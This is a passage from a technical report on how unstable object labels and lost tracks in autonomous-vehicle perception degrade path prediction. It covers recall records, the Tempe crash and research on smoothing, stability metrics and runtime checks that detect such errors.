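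The table contains only faults that companies found, so it probably makes this look easier than it is. If a company blamed a minor collision on another driver and investigated no further, there would be no recall to count. Companies also have some discretion over whether to file a recall report. Cruise filed its 2022 report partly in deference to NHTSA, and Zoox argued for months that its hard braking was not a defect.

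Finding a fault is also easier than fixing it, and only later driving can show whether a recall was enough. Waymo's freeway problem returned within about three months of the update. Waymo also issued a recall because its vehicles moved off before school buses had finished loading or unloading. That recall followed 12 traffic citations and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo installed it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*.

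### What absence from these records can prove

A changing label has to pass through several stages before it appears in a public record:

expected entries = encounters × chance of a harmful label change × chance that it causes a reportable event × chance that the company finds and publishes the cause

Suppose a fleet encounters 100,000 pedestrians crossing the road, and label changes spoil the predicted path for 1% of them. If one in a thousand of those errors causes a reportable event, and the company publishes the cause half the time, the expected number of reports identifying label changes as the cause is 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.5. The software would have made 1,000 dangerous predictions, yet there would be about a 61% chance that the records contained no such report.

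If no collisions occur in n independent encounters, the true collision rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For the 500 jaywalking encounters assumed earlier for Uber's Tempe route, that limit is about one collision in 167 encounters, which would be a terrible rate.

The absence of label changes from recalls is somewhat more informative for recent robotaxis. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox traced several low-harm collisions to specific errors within days or weeks. If history resets had repeatedly caused collisions in their fleets, at least one company would probably have found the problem and described something like it. This is only moderate evidence that such collisions were rare, because a phrase like Waymo's "incorrectly predicted the future motion" could also describe a prediction that failed when the object's history was lost.

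The same argument hardly applies to Level 2 cars. California's test reports have never covered them, and the federal order covers only some of their crashes. When a driver brakes because the car did not respond to a crossing truck, there is normally no public report. The lack of reported label changes in Tesla or Ford cars is therefore almost no evidence that their labels are stable.

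## Experiments on unstable labels, and tools that find them in ordinary driving

Researchers can study unstable labels without waiting for a crash by changing an object's label or damaging its track in recorded drives, then measuring how much worse the predicted path becomes. They can also search the software's ordinary output for objects whose labels keep changing. Most research on path prediction has avoided the problem by testing on cleaned-up perception results. According to a survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), models trained on such data often handle the errors of a real system poorly.

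Labels still matter in recent designs. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), another survey, describes a design that first classifies an object and then passes it to a prediction module for that class. A wrong label could send a pedestrian to a module meant for vehicles.

### Changing the label but keeping the track

*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) came closest to testing the effect of the label alone. Its predictor, HAICU, receives an object's past positions and the probability of every class at each moment. The paper compared HAICU with a version that treats the most likely class as certain. Both versions kept the object's track when its label changed.

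The researchers used Lyft's dataset, which contains 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto, California, and their own, PUP, which contains 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo with the classifier's raw probabilities. On PUP, the average error in predicted position three seconds ahead was 1.41 m when the prediction used only the most likely label and 1.35 m when it used all the probabilities. On Lyft's data, the corresponding errors were 0.95 m and 0.94 m.

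These differences are small, and the one on PUP could be due to chance, since each figure has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04 m. A second measure, based on how much probability the model assigned to the path the object took, showed a clearer gain on PUP. A difference was unlikely to appear on Lyft's data, because its classifier nearly always assigned one class a probability close to 1, even when that class was wrong, so the two versions of the predictor received almost the same input.

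A few large errors can be hard to see in an average. In one PUP scene, the classifier was very unsure about a moving vehicle, and using all the probabilities reduced the final error by 3.9 m. The researchers also set the probabilities by hand so that every object in a scene was labelled a pedestrian with certainty. The model then predicted that all of them would move at walking speed, including two vehicles driving along the road, even though it still had the vehicles' past positions and speeds. Uber's lane goal seems to have had a similar effect at Tempe, but this model had learned from data to favour the label, without a written rule.

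None of this measures how much a flipping label worsens predictions. That would require running one predictor twice on the same objects, once with the changing labels and once with a steady label. For the older predictors tested on PUP, the researchers even removed the flips by giving each object its most frequent label throughout.

### Damaging the whole track

Tracking errors do far more harm. In *MTP*, Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) combined the AB3DMOT tracker with a separate path predictor and ran them on two public driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. For objects that the tracker had confused with others or partly lost, they compared predictions from the faulty tracks with predictions from the true ones.

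In an identity switch, one object's track continues under a different ID number. For the affected objects, the average error over a one-second forecast on KITTI rose from 0.10 m to 2.82 m. On nuScenes, where the forecast covers six seconds, it rose from 0.47 m to 8.35 m, and broken or partly lost tracks raised it even more. The predictor made up to 20 attempts per object on KITTI and 10 on nuScenes, and only the closest was scored. A car has no way to identify the closest attempt in advance, so these scores probably understate the error it would face.

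An identity switch can be worse than a history reset because it can produce a false motion estimate rather than no estimate. Suppose two pedestrians stand 2 m apart and the tracker swaps them between readings 0.1 seconds apart. Without filtering, the new positions imply that each moved at 2 / 0.1 = 20 m/s. A Kalman filter would smooth the jump, but Weng and colleagues found that the false speed usually lasted for a few frames.

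How long the error lasts also matters. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) inserted identity switches at random, with a 1% chance per track. One track-based model's performance fell by 35.5% when a switch lasted for two consecutive moments and by 59.1% when it lasted until the end of the scene. A model that used no tracks outperformed the track-based ones once the chance of a switch exceeded 0.8%.

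In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the test that most resembles a history reset. They gave QCNet, a published predictor, every object's current position, velocity and class, but hid the numbers that link each object's detections over time, so QCNet could not tell where the object had been. On Argoverse 2, a large collection of 11-second recordings, the error of the best of six predictions at the end of the forecast rose from 1.29 m to 3.23 m. The share of objects for which QCNet missed by more than 2 m rose from 16% to 52%.

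Much of that increase seems to have come from QCNet's training, which used only objects with tracks. When Xu and colleagues retrained part of it with the past randomly hidden, the error fell to 1.49 m. Their own predictor, HiMAP, had an error of 1.33 m without using track numbers. It records which parts of the road were occupied at each earlier moment and estimates where each object came from.

Engineers can therefore limit the harm from a lost track by planning for it. But these predictors still had each object's current velocity, which a system normally calculates from the track. Uber's software had no usable speed from lidar just after a reset, so retraining its predictor in the same way would probably have helped less.

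The table lists the main results. The figures from Weng and colleagues are averages over the whole forecast for the affected objects only. The others are errors at the end of the forecast, averaged over all objects, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Test | Data | What changed | Error without the change | Error with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ivanovic and colleagues | Lyft | Label: top class only | 0.94 m | 0.95 m |
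| Ivanovic and colleagues | PUP | Label: top class only | 1.35 m | 1.41 m |
| Weng and colleagues | KITTI | Track: identity switches | 0.10 m | 2.82 m |
| Weng and colleagues | nuScenes | Track: identity switches | 0.47 m | 8.35 m |
| Weng and colleagues | KITTI | Track: broken or partly lost | 0.18 m | 1.62 m |
| Weng and colleagues | nuScenes | Track: broken or partly lost | 0.62 m | 14.52 m |
| Xu and colleagues | Argoverse 2 | Track: hidden, no retraining | 1.29 m | 3.23 m |
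| Xu and colleagues | Argoverse 2 | Track: hidden, with retraining | 1.29 m | 1.49 m |

These results support the view that a changing label is most dangerous when it also makes the system lose an object's history. They do not prove it, because no row describes an experiment that changed a tracked object's label and then deleted its history, as Uber's software did.

Xu and colleagues also found that QCNet had to build up new history for 1.3 to 1.4 seconds before it was as accurate as HiMAP. At Tempe, no label lasted longer than 1.1 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, so a predictor that recovered at QCNet's rate would not have reached that accuracy by then. The comparison is loose, because HiMAP's accuracy is a demanding target and a straight-line projection of Herzberg's steady walk would have needed less history.

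### Repairing the track

One remedy is to delay deciding which detection belongs to which object. Weng and colleagues kept up to 20 possible sets of tracks and made predictions from all of them. With 20 sets, and the same number of final predictions as before, the average error for objects with identity switches fell from 2.82 m to 0.75 m on KITTI and from 8.35 m to 3.92 m on nuScenes. Those errors are still seven or eight times the error with true tracks.

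The tracker slows down as sets are added. It processed 207 frames a second with one set, 25 with ten and 8 with twenty. At 8 frames a second it could not keep up with a lidar that sweeps ten times a second, though faster code might fix that.

Another approach predicts paths without first deciding which detections belong to the same object. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Track Is It Anyway?*, gave the predictor the detections and a score for how well each pair of them matched. This cut prediction errors by up to 57.9% overall, and by up to 88.6% in cases with tracking errors. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) instead links detections whose predicted paths agree. If a person's predicted path suddenly changes under a new track number, the software looks for an older track that fits better.

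Newer work also gives the predictor information about how reliable each past position is. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) replaces each position with a probability distribution, which is wider if the detector's estimate of the person's location was uncertain or if several detections could have been the same person. The predictor can then give less weight to doubtful positions. The method does not cover missing positions or identity switches that have already happened, so it would not restore a history that the software had deleted.

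### Smoothing a label over time

A system can also make the label itself steadier by combining successive scores. Suppose a classifier chooses between "bicycle" and one other class, and scores "bicycle" at 0.60, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.45. If the software picks the higher-scoring class each time, the label changes at every step.

To combine the scores, the software can convert each score s into odds, s / (1 − s), and multiply:

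new odds = old odds × s / (1 − s)

Starting from even odds of 1, the calculation goes as follows.

| Score for "bicycle" | Label from that score alone | Odds from that score | Combined odds | Combined probability of "bicycle" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | Bicycle | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | Alternative | 0.82 | 1.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | Bicycle | 1.50 | 1.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 | Alternative | 0.82 | 1.51 | 0.60 |

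The combined probability never falls below 0.5, so the label stays at "bicycle". But the object could be a pedestrian whose bicycle dominates the sensor data, in which case smoothing would produce a steady wrong label.

Combining the full scores can also identify a class that never ranks first. Suppose one reading gives vehicle 0.50, pedestrian 0.40 and bicycle 0.10, and the next gives vehicle 0.10, pedestrian 0.40 and bicycle 0.50. The top label changes from vehicle to bicycle. But if the three classes start out equally likely, multiplying each class's two scores gives 0.05 for vehicle, 0.16 for pedestrian and 0.05 for bicycle, which makes "pedestrian" 62% likely. A majority vote among the top labels could not choose pedestrian. Combining the scores might have helped at Tempe, but nobody outside Uber can check without them.

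Multiplying the odds is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one moment does not make the same mistake more likely at the next. Consecutive readings of a road user are often not independent. The classifier may make the same mistake every time it sees a person from the same angle with the same bicycle in front of her. Ten scores of 0.60 would give odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and a probability of 98%, even if the ten readings contained hardly more information than one.

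The software would then need 21 scores of 0.45 to bring the probability back below one half. At ten readings a second, that takes 2.1 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 42 m. Engineers can reduce the problem by giving each new score less weight. At a fifth of the normal weight, the ten readings would give odds of only 1.5², or a probability of 69%.

Evidence from real driving suggests that wrong labels often persist. Ivanovic and colleagues tried to remove label changes from the Lyft data with a majority vote over five readings, or half a second, but this corrected only 1–3% of cases. Such a vote can remove a wrong label that lasts one or two readings, so most of the labels must have lasted longer. Some of the changes were probably corrections, such as "unknown" becoming "car" as the object got closer, and smoothing should not remove those.

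Da Silva Martins and colleagues note that position errors also tend to carry over from one moment to the next, because tracking filters respond gradually. They therefore train their predictor with errors that drift over time instead of independent ones.

At Tempe, a half-second vote might have steadied the label while it alternated between "vehicle" and "other". It would not have removed the full second of "other" before that, or the 1.1 seconds of "bicycle" afterwards.

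### Why motion should be separate from the label

Smoothing makes label changes less frequent but doesn't reduce the harm they cause. A wrong label still has to be corrected, and if every change deletes the object's history, even a correct change discards past positions that are useful whatever the object is called. A system can avoid this by keeping one record of the object's motion and a separate set of class probabilities. Uber later achieved roughly the same result by keeping the history when a label changed.

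The class can still influence the prediction. With the past positions stored separately, the probability of a path is the sum, over all classes, of

probability of the class × probability of the path, given the class and past positions

Suppose an object is 60% likely to be a bicycle and 40% likely to be a pedestrian. If the predictor, given the object's history, assigns a 10% chance of crossing to a bicycle and 90% to a pedestrian, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%. A system that used only the top label would estimate 10%, then 90% when the label changed to pedestrian. A planner can slow down for a 42% risk without waiting for the classifier to settle on a label.

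This kind of mixture can be less accurate on average. Ivanovic and colleagues tested a version that combined separate forecasts for each class. On PUP, its final error was 1.64 m, compared with 1.41 m for the version that used only the top label. They think the forecasts competed with one another during training. Their better-performing design gave all the class probabilities to a single predictor. Both designs keep the object's track, which matters more here.

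### Measuring how steady a detector is

Standard accuracy scores do not show how steady a detector is. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, developed a separate measure called the Stability Index, which compares detections of the same object at two successive moments:

SI = confidence stability × (position stability + size stability + heading stability) / 3

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and a perfectly steady detection scores 1. The calculation accounts for the object's real movement, so a detection does not score lower just because the car moved. If the confidence part is 0.9 and the other three parts are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the score is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.81.

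The researchers tested popular detectors on Waymo's public driving data and found no evident correlation between this index and the usual accuracy scores. A company that picks the most accurate detector may therefore get an unsteady one. They also trained a detector to make similar errors at neighbouring moments, which raised its index for vehicles from 80.52 to 86.00 out of 100. This makes training more complicated but adds no computation on the road.

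The index has no term for an object's label, so a label change could affect it only indirectly, for instance through a drop in confidence. It also requires someone to mark each object's true position in every frame, which is feasible for a test set but far too expensive for all of a fleet's ordinary driving.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a good tracker can hide a detector's unstable labels. Engineers therefore need to measure stability both before and after tracking. If the labels are unstable before tracking but stable afterwards, the tracker is compensating, and it may stop doing so in an unusual scene.

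### Checks for flickering objects

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) introduces model assertions, short pieces of code that flag likely errors in a model's output without needing the correct answers. The paper cites the Tempe crash as a reason for such checks, and one of its examples flags an object that rapidly changes class.

A developer writes a consistency check by specifying how to recognise the same object in different frames, which of its attributes should stay the same, and how quickly it may appear or disappear. The software then flags any object that breaks these rules and can suggest a correction, usually the attribute's most common value. In a driving log, the track number could identify the object, and the label could be the attribute that should stay the same.

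The researchers tested their "flicker" check, which looks for vehicles that vanish and reappear too quickly, on video from a fixed traffic camera. They examined 50 of the cases it flagged. The detector had made a mistake in 48 of them, and the code that matched vehicles between frames was at fault in the other two. The false-alarm rate was therefore 4% if only the detector's errors count as correct flags, and zero if both kinds do. With a sample of 50, the true false-alarm rate under the first definition could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

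The check took only 18 lines of code, or 60 with its supporting functions. It also found errors that the detector had made with high confidence, some ranking in the top 6% of all its detections. This matters for unstable labels because a classifier like the one in the Lyft data can assign very high confidence to each label in turn, and a tool that flags only low-confidence labels would miss those changes.

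Flickering is a form of inconsistent detection, so this result does not give a false-alarm rate for changing labels. The closest result comes from medicine, where Kang and colleagues wrote a check for heart recordings that flagged cases where the software's diagnosis changed and then changed back within 30 seconds. All 50 of the flagged cases they examined were errors.

A check for label changes in driving logs should raise few false alarms, because if an object hasn't changed, two different labels for it cannot both be right. The main exceptions are real changes. For example, under Waymo's labelling rules, the label for someone who gets off a bicycle and starts pushing it should change from "cyclist" to "pedestrian". Different names for similar things, such as "van" and "bus", could also cause unimportant alarms.

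Kang and colleagues did not report how many errors the check missed. They did not use it on nuScenes because they judged two images a second too few. At that rate, at least half of the changes in Herzberg's label at Tempe could have fallen between frames. A company needs logs at close to the full sensor rate to find such changes.

The flagged cases can also improve the detector. The researchers retrained their traffic-camera model on automatically corrected examples, which raised its accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels. Correcting label changes automatically would need more care, because the most common label may be wrong. At Tempe, it could not have been "pedestrian", because the software never chose that label.

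### Rules in temporal logic

Engineers can also write such checks in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. A rule against label changes could be written as

for every object i in the current frame: if i was in the previous frame, then label(i, now) = label(i, before)

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses a formal language that can express perception requirements, such as the rule that an object should not change classes. A formal rule has one exact meaning, so different teams can apply it to different systems and compare the results.

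Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built *PerceMon*, a tool that checks such rules while the perception software is running. They connected it to a driving simulator and staged scenes in which detectors often fail, such as a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. One rule required that any object detected with over 80% confidence away from the edge of the image also appear in the previous frame with over 70% confidence. Another required an object's bounding boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%.

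Neither rule checked the label, although the language allows it. The researchers reported how long the checks took but not how many problems they found or how many alarms were false. With an average of ten objects in view, each check took about 0.0005 to 0.0006 seconds per frame, far less than the 0.1 seconds between lidar sweeps. But that was 27 to 39 times as long as with five objects, so the checks could be too slow on a crowded street. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of different objects that a rule mentions. A rule that compares an object only with its own past should need fairly little computation, and a search of stored logs does not have to run in real time.

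### Finding the changes that matter

These tools can find unstable output, but there may be far too much of it for people to review. In the Lyft data, 2.1% of roughly 20.4 million objects changed class at least once. That is about 430,000 objects in 1,118 hours of driving, or 380 per hour. At one minute per object, an engineer would need more than six hours to review each hour of driving. The true workload could be somewhat smaller, because the data come in 25-second scenes and the same object may appear in more than one.

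Most of these changes were probably harmless. Many of the objects would have been parked, far away or moving out of the car's path. Others would have had much the same predicted path under either label. The data don't show how many changes affected the car's plan.

Ignoring changes that involve the label "unknown" would leave only about 14,500 objects in the Lyft data, or 13 per hour. But it would also have discarded most of the changes at Tempe, where the label kept switching to and from "other".

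Distance is also a poor filter. Weng and colleagues counted about 1,000 tracking errors within 15 m of the car in 50 minutes of nuScenes data, and reasoned that nearby objects matter most for planning. But Herzberg was still about 22 m away when her label last changed, so a search limited to 15 m would have missed all of her label changes.

It would be better to rank each change by its effect on the car's planned braking or steering. A tool could replay the log twice, first with the labels and resets as they happened, then with the object's history intact and its label held steady. It would repeat the second run for each plausible label, since the steady label might be wrong. Engineers should first review the cases where the planned braking or steering differs most between runs.

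If the software sometimes labels a parked van a bus, both replays would give the same plan, so the case would go to the bottom of the list. Herzberg's case would probably have been near the top, because a replay that kept her earlier positions could have led to a plan to brake in time.

Parts of this tool already exist. HAICU can make "what-if" predictions with altered class probabilities, and model assertions can return a severity score instead of a yes or no, so a developer could use the difference between the two plans as the score. But Weng and colleagues left the effect of tracking errors on planning to future work. The Stability Index is also an average that gives a distant parked car the same weight as a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle.

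Other road users in a replayed log cannot respond to the new plan, so replay is better for ranking cases than for deciding whether a crash would have happened. Replay also requires the company to have saved the labels, tracks and plans, and regulators do not generally require companies to save them.

### Whether end-to-end models remove the problem

Some newer systems have no label to check. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes models that learn to predict the paths of other road users directly from raw sensor data. A full end-to-end driving system also produces the car's own path or controls. Without a separate label, there can be no written rule that deletes an object's history whenever its label changes, so such a design removes that particular fault, which was found at Tempe.

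Many recent models are only partly like this. According to *ForeSight* (2025), which presents a joint detection and forecasting system, most recent methods of this kind still enforce tracking. During training, they tie each internal "query" to a particular real object. If a query later loses its object or picks up another one, the effect could be much the same as a lost track or an identity switch. HiMAP avoids track numbers but still takes the object's class as an input, so a wrong label could distort its predictions.

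A model with no explicit classes may still respond to a person pushing a bicycle partly as it would to a cyclist and partly as it would to a pedestrian, and the balance may shift from moment to moment. Ivanovic and colleagues note that end-to-end methods include class probabilities only implicitly, which makes the effects of uncertainty hard to examine. Their experiment, which relabelled every object as a pedestrian, could not be run on a model with no class input. End-to-end design therefore probably hides some of the instability instead of removing it, although how much remains in current driving systems is unknown.

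Engineers can still test such a system from the outside by removing one camera frame from a recording, or changing the brightness slightly, and checking whether the planned path jumps. A large jump after a trivial change would be a sign of instability, even if nobody could say which internal feature caused it.

A steady plan can still be unsafe, as the one at Tempe was, so engineers also need to compare the plan with what happened next. A log of an ordinary drive records where each pedestrian went over the following seconds, so a tool can search it for moments when the car planned to drive through a place someone was about to enter. This works with or without labels. It can also find near misses in which the operator intervened or the pedestrian stopped in time, but the tool would then have to estimate where the car or person would otherwise have gone, which involves some of the same uncertainty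 as path prediction.
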